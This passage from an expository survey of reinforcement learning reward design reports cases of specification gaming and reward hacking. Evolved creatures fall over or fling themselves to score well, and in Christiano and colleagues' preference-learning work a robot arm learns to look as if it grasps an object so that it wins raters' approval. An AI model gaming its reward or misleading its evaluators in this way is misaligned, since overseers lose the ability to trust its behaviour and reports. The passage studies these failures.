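If hiders know how to build shelters, that knowledge should help in other tasks. Baker and colleagues tested this on five single-agent tasks, comparing networks trained on hide-and-seek with networks trained to seek novelty and networks that started from random values. For four of the tasks, they reset each network's last layer and then continued training. For the fifth, object counting, they left the policy unchanged and trained only a small classifier on the network's memory.

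| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
| --- | --- |
| Lock a hidden box and return to the start | slightly better than both baselines |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | slightly better than both baselines |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both baselines |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents |
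| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final level as random values, reached slightly more slowly |

The last row is surprising because networks that had built forts in the game gained nothing from that experience when the task was to build a shelter. The test differs from the game in that the agent works alone, nobody is looking for it, and it is protecting a cylinder instead of itself. Resetting the last layer may also have destroyed part of the skill. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills are tied too closely to the game they learned them in to be easy to reuse.

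They also ran the tests on networks saved at each of the six stages. On the two tasks that involve arranging boxes, networks from the first stage, which had never built or climbed anything, did about as well as later ones. The advantage on the marked sites therefore probably comes from a more basic skill than fort building, such as navigating or keeping track of objects. On the task of returning to the start, which tests memory, sixth-stage networks did 20% better than first-stage ones. However, first-stage networks were very good at counting hidden boxes, and later ones lost that ability.

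The skill was less fragile inside the game, where the hiders' reward fell only gradually when the researchers raised the number of hiders from three to as many as six, or added a third and fourth ramp. The agents had learned to play this game and somewhat larger versions of it well, which is a more modest achievement than the phrase "tool use" might suggest. Each test covers three training runs, or six for the marked sites, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

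### Creatures that scored well in the wrong way

Similar cases were reported before box surfing. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Karl Sims (1994) evolved the bodies of simulated creatures as well as their behaviour. Each creature had a few blocks connected by joints and a small control network that moved them, and a single set of inherited instructions described both the blocks and the network. Sims's program measured how well each creature could swim, walk or jump, and bred the next generation from the best.

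Sims wanted to evolve creatures that walked, and his program measured how fast they moved across the ground. A tall, rigid creature can move fast just by falling over. When a ten-metre pole topples, its centre of mass ends up five metres to one side, without any legs, joints or control network. Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Sims's creatures evolved to do this, and that some added a somersault to get further. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature collapse into a stable position before the measurement began.

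Other details of Sims's scoring seem to address similar problems. He measured how far a swimmer got from its starting point, so that swimming in circles would not earn a high score. He also gave extra weight to speed near the end of the test, so that a single good push at the beginning would not be enough. These measuring rules contributed a lot to the result, though a reader who saw only the graceful swimmers at the end would credit evolution.

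Lehman and colleagues also describe how Peter Krčah tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Many jumped, but some grew into tall towers and stood still. He then scored them by the greatest height reached by whichever block started lowest, a measure that a tower can't raise by standing still. The new scores were nearly ten times as good. When he looked at the creatures, he found that they had heavy heads on long thin poles. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up through the air.

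When Krčah tuned the reward, his second score ruled out the one bad solution he had seen but allowed another he hadn't thought of. The potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell would not have helped him, because they preserve whichever policies are best under the basic score, and here that score was wrong. Saying that the creatures cheated, as people often do, explains little, because nothing in them represented jumping as their task.

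In a third case from the collection, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to be able to walk even with damaged legs, so they searched for gaits with every possible combination of feet touching the ground. They had assumed that walking with no feet touching the ground was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The score counted only contact by the feet, and the researchers had not considered that the robot could walk on other parts of its legs. They were pleased with the result.

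### The robots of *Arc Raiders*

With the evolved creatures, the researchers measured something other than what they wanted. In a commercial game from 2025, the mismatch is mostly between what the developers built and what the players thought they saw.

*Arc Raiders* is a multiplayer shooter by Embark Studios, in which players search a ruined Earth for supplies while robots hunt them. After its release in October 2025, players began to suspect that the robots were learning from them. PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning* reports that the robots seemed to players to be searching common hiding places and finding better angles of attack. Players also watched Leapers, jumping robots with several legs, squeeze into tighter and tighter spaces.

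Virgil Watkins, the game's design director, told PC Gamer that machine learning was "literally only for teaching them to walk and navigate the environment." He said Embark's designers and engineers created the clever behaviour and attacks. He had told PCGamesN much the same before the game came out, so the explanation predates the rumour.

Martin Singh-Blom, who leads machine learning research at Embark, gives more detail in 80 Level's interview *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*. The legged robots use a policy trained with reinforcement learning, because the team found no other method that worked. Flying robots use ordinary control systems. Conventional game software, such as behaviour trees (branching sets of rules written by people), controls where the robots go and what they do. If a box stands in a robot's way, the behaviour tree may direct the robot forward,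 and the learned policy determines whether it climbs over the box or walks around it.

Embark's publicity gives a different impression. In *The Evolution of ARC Raiders EP3* (2025), Embark Studios promised to show how the developers used machine learning to "simulate real intelligence and tactical thinking" in the robots. Singh-Blom's account deserves more weight because it is specific, agrees with what Watkins said on two occasions, and gives his own team less credit. But players who believed the robots had learned their tactics could have got the idea from the company.

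The robots have also changed in response to players, but more slowly, through work by Embark's staff. Singh-Blom told 80 Level that when his team sees interesting behaviour it wants more of, perhaps in a YouTube video, it builds training scenes that encourage it. The team varies the placement of objects in these scenes so that the behaviour doesn't depend on one layout. FRVR's *Embark says Arc Raiders’ robots don’t learn “on player data”* (2026) quotes him on an example from the game's early days. Embark's staff saw streamers hiding in a tunnel that the Leaper couldn't enter, and improved the robot until it could. FRVR says they did this through better pathfinding and detection, so such changes don't always involve more training.

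The tunnel stopped being safe because Embark's employees learned about it and gave the robots a way in. A player who noticed the change and concluded that the robots had learned about the tunnel was wrong only about who had learned. The exchange resembles the one in hide-and-seek, where one side finds a shelter and the other finds a way in, except that the seekers learned to do so through training.

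A change to the robots' senses can also look like learning. According to 80 Level's interview, robots in an early version perceived their surroundings as a grid of ground heights measured from above. This worked in fields but failed in buildings, presumably because one height per spot can't describe both a floor and the roof over it. When the team replaced this system, robots could suddenly find their way around indoors. To players who had been relying on houses for shelter, this would have looked like a new tactic.

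Even the learned movement has several sources. In *Learning to Move*, a summary of a Game Developers Conference talk, Singh-Blom (2026) writes that each motion "emerges from experience, not scripts," and also mentions methods that combine reinforcement learning with animation. In the 80 Level interview, he says that Embark nearly cut the learned movement several times because it didn't look good enough, but kept it thanks to a technique called adversarial motion priors. In this technique, a second network learns to distinguish the agent's movements from a set of example movements, and the agent gets extra reward when the network classifies its movements as examples. Whoever supplies the examples therefore influences how the agent moves.

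The robots also get help from artificial forces. Push Square's *As ARC Raiders Takes Off, Developer Embark Defends Its Use of AI* (2025) quotes Embark's Strandberg on the "fantastic emergent moments" that learning creates, such as a robot trying to rebalance after its leg is shot off. Singh-Blom explained at the conference that part of this is a trick. According to ConsolePCGaming's *Arc Raiders’ enemies quietly cheat physics with an under-the-hood “magic” aid*, which summarises a GamesRadar+ report on the talk, a robot that has lost several legs can keep moving by applying "magic torque", small twisting forces that no part of its body produces. Using them reduces the robot's reward during training, so it learns to do without them when it can. Singh-Blom confirms the general idea to 80 Level, saying that his team can use magic forces to lift robots when they fall, which isn't possible with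 real robots.

When a three-legged Leaper lurches upright and keeps coming, the player is seeing partly a learned skill and partly the effect of an invisible force that Embark added to help it. The proportion depends on the size of the penalty for using that force. If the penalty were very small, training would do little to produce a robot that could balance, but if it were very large, badly damaged robots would probably just lie on the ground. The designers looked for a level in between that seemed natural on screen, and the better they did this, the harder it is for a player to distinguish the skill from the help.

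Box surfing also relies on a force that a real body couldn't produce. OpenAI's researchers accidentally allowed this and discovered it when the seekers started using it, whereas Embark deliberately added its version and penalised its use.

### Selection, numbers and hindsight

Singh-Blom told 80 Level about an internal video of a Leaper inside a dome that nobody at Embark knew it could enter, and said it was hard to tell how the robot had got there. An explosion might have thrown it in, which would have taken no skill. Or it might have squeezed through a gap, in which case its learned movement solved a problem that no one had set it.

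He also pointed out that in a game with millions of players, one-in-a-million events happen all the time. If a million people each meet ten robots in an evening, an accident with that probability will happen about ten times, and people will share the clip of the robot in the dome, not clips of the millions that walked into things. Lehman and colleagues gathered their collection by asking researchers for surprising anecdotes. They published first-hand accounts, so there is little reason to doubt that the events took place. But the collection can't show how often evolution surprises researchers, because those with nothing odd to report didn't contribute.

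A single case can be enough to disprove a belief. Baker and colleagues believed that locked ramps would end the contest until the seekers surfed, and one successful run was enough to prove them wrong. Showing that a result is typical takes more runs. Baker and colleagues plot three training runs of the main game. Even if all three go through all six stages, the true success rate could be as low as 37%, since a process that works 37% of the time will succeed three times in a row in about one attempt out of twenty. For *Arc Raiders* there is no set of runs to compare, only one product that a team of five to ten people worked on for years, changing the training, the senses and the rules as they went.

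The stages were also named afterwards, by people who already knew how the games had developed. The start of surfing appears in the statistics that Baker and colleagues tracked only as a slight increase in how far boxes move, so somebody had to watch the games to identify it. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box. The name of this last stage, "surf defence", wrongly suggests that they had solved the problem.

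## Experiments that change the reward

A case report usually covers one reward, so it can't show what the same agent would have learned under another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, trained agents in one small world under 5,196 different rewards. They also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour each to write a good reward for that world.

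### Thousands of rewards for one small world

The world, Hungry-Thirsty, comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). It is a grid with a few walls, food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. A game lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking itself adds nothing to the score, but an agent that never drinks will soon be unable to eat.

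A reward in this world consists of four numbers:

| State of the agent | The score itself | One participant's reward | Best reward in the 2009 search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| fed, but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 1 |
| fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For each of the 5,196 rewards, Booth and colleagues trained ten agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the return from each action, and added up their scores. Then they changed the discount factor and repeated the process. How well a reward worked with a discount factor of 0.99 barely predicted how well it worked with 0.8. The rank correlation was 0.07, which means that the better of two rewards at one discount factor was also better at the other in roughly 53 or 54 cases out of 100.

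Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers tried 107 rewards, all written by their participants, with four algorithms. Only one of the six pairs of algorithms gave results that agreed more than weakly on which rewards were good. In the same world, one reward led to a total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. The researchers chose this case because it was extreme, but in 30 further runs the averages were nearer 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

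Reward tuning complicates ablations. Suppose designers tune a reward until their agent does well, then remove one part of the learning algorithm and find that the agent does badly. As Booth and colleagues point out, the designers may have fitted the reward to the algorithm with that part in it. The agent might have done well without that part under another reward, so the usual conclusion that the part was important may be wrong.

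### What the participants wrote

Every algorithm available to the participants could learn from the plain score, but 29 of the 30 shaped their rewards anyway. Sixteen ended up with a reward that made a wrong policy optimal in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

The main cause was scoring each state by how good it seemed, which 25 of the participants did at some point. One of them reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty, which led to the participant's reward in the table. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the reward looks sensible.

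By a rough calculation, the agent can earn more by staying at the water than by going for food when the two are nine steps apart, the worst arrangement of the smaller grid. On a lucky trip, it earns 2.7 on the way to the food and about 9 from the nine or so meals it eats before it gets thirsty, then loses 9 on the walk back. Its total is 2.7 in 27 steps, whereas staying at the water can earn it up to 0.3 per step, or about 8 in the same time. About six trips in ten are less lucky, because the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food. The participant had judged each state separately, but the agent maximises its total reward over many steps.

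Booth and colleagues also found that participants fitted their rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was right at least in the easiest arrangements, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. The test left out the algorithms the participants had chosen, so the discarded rewards may have been worse with those.

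A bad agent can therefore come from a reward that misspecifies the task, or from one that specifies it correctly but that a particular algorithm can't learn from. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the exploitation of loopholes to a misspecified task and not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. This account fits the agent that drinks for ever, but not the second kind of failure.

A reward that has passed the designers' inspection may still fail with more capable agents. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that, past certain thresholds of capability, agents trained on a faulty reward behaved in qualitatively different ways and did much worse at what the designers actually wanted. People who tune a reward on a weak agent may therefore never see the fault.

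Language models can now tune rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as program code, trains an agent on it, receives the results and revises the code. In one round, the model wrote eight rewards for a task in which a robot arm presses a button. After a million steps of training on each, the agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained on the worst never succeeded. Chance may explain some of the gap, but the world and the algorithm were the same for all eight.

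The study also tested 30 variations on this procedure, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds improved the results less and less, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of terms they had already written.

### Help that disappears before the end

Designers can also remove extra rewards before training ends. At OpenAI, Bansal and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoid robots to compete in games such as sumo wrestling, where the aim is to push the opponent out of the ring. By the end of training, the robots' rewards depended only on whether they won or lost. The robots learned to tackle, duck and fake.

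According to OpenAI, the wrestlers at first trained with an extra reward. To make it, the researchers took an existing reward for teaching a humanoid to walk, removed the part that rewarded speed, and added a penalty for distance from the centre of the ring. They slowly reduced this extra reward to zero.

In the corridor with the coin and the chest, a temporary bonus can have a permanent effect. An agent that steps right only one time in five almost never reaches the chest. Suppose the designers add a bonus for steps to the right until the agent takes them four times in five. It now reaches the chest in 94% of games, and the chest's own reward is enough to keep it going right, so the designers can remove the bonus. The reward is then the same as if they had never intervened, and someone who trained a new agent from a description of that reward might well get one that collects coins.

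For the same reason, a temporary bonus doesn't have to take the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe. A bonus that would make pacing the best policy can still be useful if the designers remove it in time. It only has to bring the agent to the point where the agent can learn from the final reward.

The wrestlers presumably had to learn to stand first. When two untrained humanoids collapse in a ring, luck mostly decides the winner, and a reward for winning reinforces whatever the winner happened to be doing. In the last part of training, the wrestlers were rewarded only for winning, but that reward is a misleading explanation of how they learned to stand.

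The early reward doesn't fully explain the wrestlers' balance. When the researchers pushed a trained wrestler with simulated wind, which it had never encountered, it stayed upright, whereas agents trained to walk fell over immediately. If those walkers had learned from the usual walking reward, they had also been rewarded for staying upright. The wrestlers' better balance probably came from being shoved by opponents.

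### People's judgements as the reward

Some behaviour, such as a backflip, is easy to recognise but hard to capture in a formula. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips of its movements and asking which they preferred.

The answers train a second network, called a reward model, which gives a number to each moment of a clip. If these numbers add up to $R_1$ for the first clip and $R_2$ for the second, the model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

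$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the model's rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first. If the person chooses the second instead, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the model's rewards as it would on any other reward. People then compare clips of its new behaviour, so the reward keeps changing as the agent improves.

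A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand choices carry at most 125 bytes, less than the text of this paragraph. That is very little information for specifying how a robot should move each joint at each moment of a flip. The choices can pick out which of the robot's existing movements look a little more like a flip. The robot has to work out the rest through practice in the simulated physics.

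In another of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. The people comparing the clips could only reward what they saw, so they had been rewarding the appearance of a grasp, much as Krčah's first formula for jumping had rewarded height.

*A Bird's-Eye View* has more recent evidence of this problem, though from only two raters, both researchers on the study. They watched clips of trained agents and judged how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores on standard robot-arm tasks, at 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot cares for a patient, and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Success in these tasks depends partly on things that are hard to judge from a video, such as the force of a touch.

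Agents could also score well on written formulas while moving unsafely or unnaturally. One agent scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Of 67 policies trained to control humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found that all nine moved unnaturally. Policies that the researchers wrote by hand to hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much as the trained ones.

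### Rewards found by search and inheritance

Singh, Lewis and Barto asked a question that designers rarely face: if evolution cares only about fitness, what should it make an animal want? In their work, fitness is an outsider's score for what the agent has learned to do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes their problem as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

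A learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces the policy $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ in world $M$ with reward $R$, and $F$ is that policy's fitness. The best reward $R^*$ is the one whose trained agents have the highest fitness on average.

Singh and colleagues tested every reward on a list rather than simulating evolution. They trained a Q-learning agent with each reward and kept the one whose agents did best in Hungry-Thirsty. The reward they kept, in the last column of the table, differs from fitness. It makes hunger slightly less bad when the agent isn't thirsty, so a hungry agent gains 0.04 per step by drinking, although drinking doesn't directly increase fitness. It also gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty, even though the second state seems better.

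With fitness as its reward, a learner that always found the best policy would work out that it had to drink in order to eat, so it would not need the extra reward for drinking. That extra reward makes up for the learner's limits, so the best reward function depends on the learner. In Booth and colleagues' version of the world, with a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 reward functions gave 0.5 for being fed and −0.05 for being hungry, and did not depend on thirst.

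In the 2009 search, the researchers still computed fitness themselves. Bailey (2025) did without that step in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*. In his simulated world, creatures called Ents eat plants and reproduce by touching one another. They share a single policy, which can keep learning throughout their lives. An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of the food it eats, the offspring it produces, the pain it suffers, and its gains and losses of four kinds of item, including coins, which are useless. Bailey chose the starting weights by trial and error: 1 for offspring, 0.3 for food and 0.3 for a coin (Bailey, 2024, preprint).

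Each Ent inherits its mother's weights and a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the Ent's rewards so far with that record. If the Ent has collected more reward from coins than expected, its offspring get a slightly higher weight for coins, and if it has collected less, they get a slightly lower one. The weight for pain is the only one that never changes.

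A mother who has collected many coins passes on a larger reward weight for them, so this rule alone does not favour useful behaviour. But when coins are plentiful, Ents that spend their time on them have less time to eat and mate, so they leave fewer offspring. The weights in the population increasingly come from mothers who collected few coins. Because all the Ents' rewards train the shared policy, the policy gradually becomes less likely to pursue coins. Bailey compares this process to a majority vote.

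To test it, he steadily increased the supply of coins past the level that had always killed off populations with fixed behaviour:

| What could change | Populations that survived a slow increase | Populations that survived a fast increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| the policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| the policy and the reward weights | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| the policy, the reward weights and the inherited bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

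In the populations that survived with unchanging bodies, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.04. When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight rose to its maximum of 1 and the weight for food fell. A strong poison, supplied at the fast rate, killed all 12 populations before they could adapt. The populations in the last row may have failed for a similar reason. Bailey suggests that harmful variations in the Ents' bodies reduced the population before changes in the reward could save it.

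Despite the result in the second row, survival may have been possible with fixed weights. Bailey notes that under the original reward, Ents could have earned more by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but the populations died out before training found such a policy. Changing the reward made a good policy easier to find in time.

The evolving reward also contributed little to the Ents' skill at finding and picking up objects. They learned this beforehand, with weights that Bailey had chosen, over many attempts in which he restarted the world whenever the population died. Afterwards, the main change was in which objects they sought. The list of things that could earn a reward was also fixed. In one experiment, Ents that had never encountered vitamins came to seek them out, starting from a weight of almost zero, but the program already included that weight.

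### One goal and no reward

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained a simulated robot arm without any reward. They gave it one observation of the desired end state, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, but no signal that it was getting closer or even that it had succeeded.

The experiments used three robot-arm tasks, and random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each. Averaged over five seeds, the agents first succeeded after 3,197 episodes at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins, and 15,895 at pushing a peg into a hole. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because no successes in 600,000 episodes is compatible with a true success rate of at most about one in 200,000. At that rate, random actions would have less than a 2% chance of succeeding within 3,197 episodes, and about an 8% chance within 15,895.

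The method builds on contrastive reinforcement learning. The agent stores everything that happens to it. Training repeatedly picks a moment from these records, with its state $s$ and action $a$, and a state $s'$ that came some time later. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns the later state into a list of the same length, $\psi(s')$. The program compares the two lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Training makes this sum large when the later state followed the moment, and small when the two were paired at random.

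The product then indicates how likely the agent is to get from $s$ to $s'$ after doing $a$, compared with how often $s'$ comes up anyway. The policy learns to choose actions that make $\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g)$ large for many goals $g$. In earlier versions, the agent also practised on goals, from easy to hard, that people had chosen. The only change Liu and colleagues made was to have the agent aim for the one hard goal whenever it collected new experience.

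They had two reasons to expect this to work badly. Until the agent reaches the goal, the records contain no example of it, so the estimates for that goal should be bogus and unable to train the policy. The method also did nothing to make the agent explore. A series of easier goals leading up to the hard one should have worked much better.

It did worse than training with the single goal, which also beat methods that used detailed hand-written rewards. Before their first success, the agents learned to move the hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up. Agents trained with different random seeds found different solutions. One slid the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin, while another picked it up and gently dropped it in.

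Liu and colleagues said they had some clues about why the method worked so well, but no clear theoretical understanding. The method stopped working when they replaced the two lists with one network that took in the state, the action and the goal. It also did worse when they trained the policy on the hard goal alone, so the agents weren't succeeding just by specialising in that goal.

"No reward" needs some qualification. People still chose the goal, and the agent's objective was to spend as much time there as possible. In a world with finitely many states, that is the same as a reward of 1 for being at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Liu and colleagues had removed only the help along the way to the goal.

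### The reward hidden in the method

A year later, Liu and others proposed an explanation. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, begin by assuming that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average of $\psi$ over the states that follow, with later states counting for less. It then follows that

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\right]$$

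Apart from the constant in front, the right-hand side is an ordinary return with reward $\psi(s)\cdot\psi(g)$ in state $s$. The agent therefore behaves as if it were rewarded for being in states that its network represents as similar to the goal.

At first this similarity is uninformative, as Liu and colleagues had expected, because the network represents nearly all states in nearly the same way, so they all resemble the goal. But training has to make the visited states distinguishable, and whatever their lists have in common doesn't help with that. Bastankhah and colleagues treat every list as an arrow of length 1. An arrow with a component of 0.9 in the goal's direction has only about 0.44 left for everything that distinguishes it from other states. If that component drops to zero, the whole length becomes available. Training thus removes the resemblance to the goal from places the agent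 has searched without success. Other places still resemble the goal, so the agent goes there next.

Once the agent finds the goal, it follows the states along the successful path in the records. Training makes those states more similar to the goal again, and the agent starts to repeat the path instead of exploring. The early estimates are therefore too high in places the agent hasn't searched, which is useful when it needs to search them. An older method, R-MAX, does something similar on purpose by assuming that every state offers the maximum reward until the agent has tried it.

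Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by removing the neural networks. They stored one short list for each state in a table and set the agent the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks. The agent still explored well. Before it first solved the puzzle, the states it visited most became less similar to the goal, and afterwards they became more similar. When the researchers replaced the lists with a separate number for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience, so the short lists mattered more than the neural networks.

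The researchers also changed the representations directly, in a maze of four rooms. When they gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent often made a detour to the patch, even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found other routes. This is good evidence that similarity to the goal drives the behaviour, because changing a mere by-product of exploration would not change the agent's route.

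The explanation is less certain for the robot arms. The proof that searched places lose their resemblance to the goal relies on lists of fixed length, which Liu and colleagues did not use in their original method. The researchers also gave the agent with the table an advantage by telling it what each action would do, and they studied mazes and the Tower of Hanoi, not robot arms. Their account gives a reason for an arm to keep seeking new situations, but the order in which the skills appeared probably depends more on the physics of the task, since a hand has to reach a block before it can push it or pick it up.

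One of the original results is also hard to reconcile with the later theory. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze a goal it could never reach, it seemed to head for the goal, got stuck, and left a fair number of states unexplored. According to the theory, the place where it was stuck should have gradually stopped looking like the goal, and the agent should have moved on. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a tabular agent an imaginary goal, it did move on and eventually reached all four rooms.

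## Experiments that change the world, the network or the code

Researchers can also keep the reward fixed, change something else and retrain the agent. These experiments are ablations too, and they can show whether a skill credited to the reward also depends on the terrain, the number of layers in the network or an unreported line of code.

### One reward on different ground

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained three simulated bodies to move forward along obstacle courses. The simplest was a two-legged walker that could not move sideways, and the others were a four-legged body and a humanoid. For every game, a program generated a new course of hurdles, gaps, platforms, walls or uneven ground. Each body had its own reward, which stayed the same on every type of course.

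The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to jump across gaps and to turn left and right around walls. Heess and colleagues report that the walker's skills appeared reliably across seeds, but they don't say how many seeds they used.

The walker's reward on each step was mostly its speed:

$$r = 10\,v - |h - 1.2| + \dots$$

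Here $v$ is the walker's forward speed in metres per second and $h$ is the height of its torso above its feet. The remaining terms reward an upright torso and penalise effort and near-collapse. Lowering the torso by 0.4 metres reduces the reward by 0.4 per step, which the walker can offset by moving 0.04 metres per second faster. So the reward slightly discourages crouching, and the walker crouches because a platform would otherwise stop it. Its upright posture needs less explanation because the reward directly encourages it.

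Heess and colleagues adapted these formulas from earlier work and did not adjust them to produce particular behaviours, but any tuning in the earlier formulas carried over.

The walker also needed to sense the terrain ahead, so it received the height of the ground at 50 points, from two metres behind it to eight metres ahead. The researchers split its network into one part for the body and another for the terrain, and found that it learned much faster than an ordinary network.

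One experiment varied only the order of the hurdles. Some courses mixed high and low hurdles, while others began with low ones and gradually raised them. The walker trained on rising hurdles improved faster on both easy and hard test courses. This fits the policy-gradient rule, since low hurdles give the walker more lucky jumps to learn from.

The researchers also compared agents trained on hurdles with agents trained on flat ground, testing both with altered friction, rubble, slopes and changed muscle strength. Training on hurdles tended to make the agents more robust, clearly so in some tests. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers compared representative agents rather than averages over many training runs.

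The humanoid's gaits varied much more between seeds, even with the same reward, world and settings, and some were comical. Some of the odd gaits were slower to learn or less successful, but others worked just as well. The humanoids had all six possible sources of skill in common, so the differences between their gaits came from chance.

### Wiring that works without trained weights

If dividing a network into two parts can speed up learning, a more carefully chosen structure might make some of the learning unnecessary. Gaier and Ha (2019) took this idea to an extreme in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*. A network normally learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each connection passes on a signal. Instead, they gave every connection the same weight and searched for wiring that would work whatever that weight was.

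Their program started with very sparse networks. It tried each one with six weight values from −2 to 2 and averaged the rewards. It then copied the better networks with small changes, such as an extra unit, an extra connection or a different formula inside a unit. When two networks did about equally well, it usually preferred the one with fewer connections.

They tested the winning networks on three tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, walking on two legs, and driving a racing car. For comparison, they used ordinary networks designed by people. Each number is the average reward over 100 trials:

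| Task and network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | All weights trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole, searched wiring | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole, ordinary network | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking, searched wiring | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking, ordinary network | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Racing, searched wiring | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
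| Racing, ordinary network | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

When all connections shared one random weight, the wiring found by search did far better than the ordinary networks on every task. After all the weights were trained, the difference almost disappeared, and the ordinary networks did slightly better at walking and racing. Someone who compared only the trained networks would conclude that wiring hardly matters.

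The pole network is small enough to follow. Some of its connections push the cart back toward the centre of the track, and one unit pushes the cart whenever the pole is still. As the cart approaches the edge, the two pushes oppose each other, the cart slows sharply, and the pole swings. This repeats until the pole is up, and later generations of the search added connections that keep it there. The mechanism still works if the pushes vary a good deal in size, but not if their directions change, so separate random weights, some positive and some negative, ruin it.

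Gaier and Ha first tried to find wiring that would work with a separate random weight for each connection. At one point they thought they had succeeded, but a bug in the code had given all the connections the same random weight. The bug led them to the method they published.

The networks in the table still depend on learning. In each search for a pole network, the program scored about 200,000 candidates with six weights apiece, or about 1.2 million trials. Reward determined which wiring survived, so the search did what training usually does, but it stored the result in the connections instead of the weights. The racing car also relied on a separate network that had already learned to compress the image of the track into 16 numbers.

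*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a related method that does work with separate random weights. It starts with a large standard network, leaves the weights unchanged, and trains only the choice of which connections to keep. A subnetwork found this way works only with the particular random weights it came from.

### What deeper networks add

Networks for reinforcement learning usually have only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper ones with contrastive reinforcement learning, the reward-free method behind the robot arms that learned from a single goal. After training, they scored each agent by how many of 1,000 steps it spent near its goal.

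Increasing the network's depth from 4 layers to 64 improved performance on all ten tasks. The main comparison used five seeds, and most of the others used three. A humanoid that had to reach a target averaged 13 steps near it with 4 layers and 649 with 64. The largest reported gain was more than a thousandfold, but it started from almost nothing, rising from 0.06 steps to 59.

The behaviour changed too. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the target. With 16 layers, it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall between the humanoid and its goal, an agent with 64 layers struggled and collapsed, but one with 256 learned to vault over the wall. The researchers continued to 1,024 layers and saw further improvement in this maze. (Only the networks that estimate the value of actions had that many. The policy stopped at 512, because training it at full depth was unstable.)

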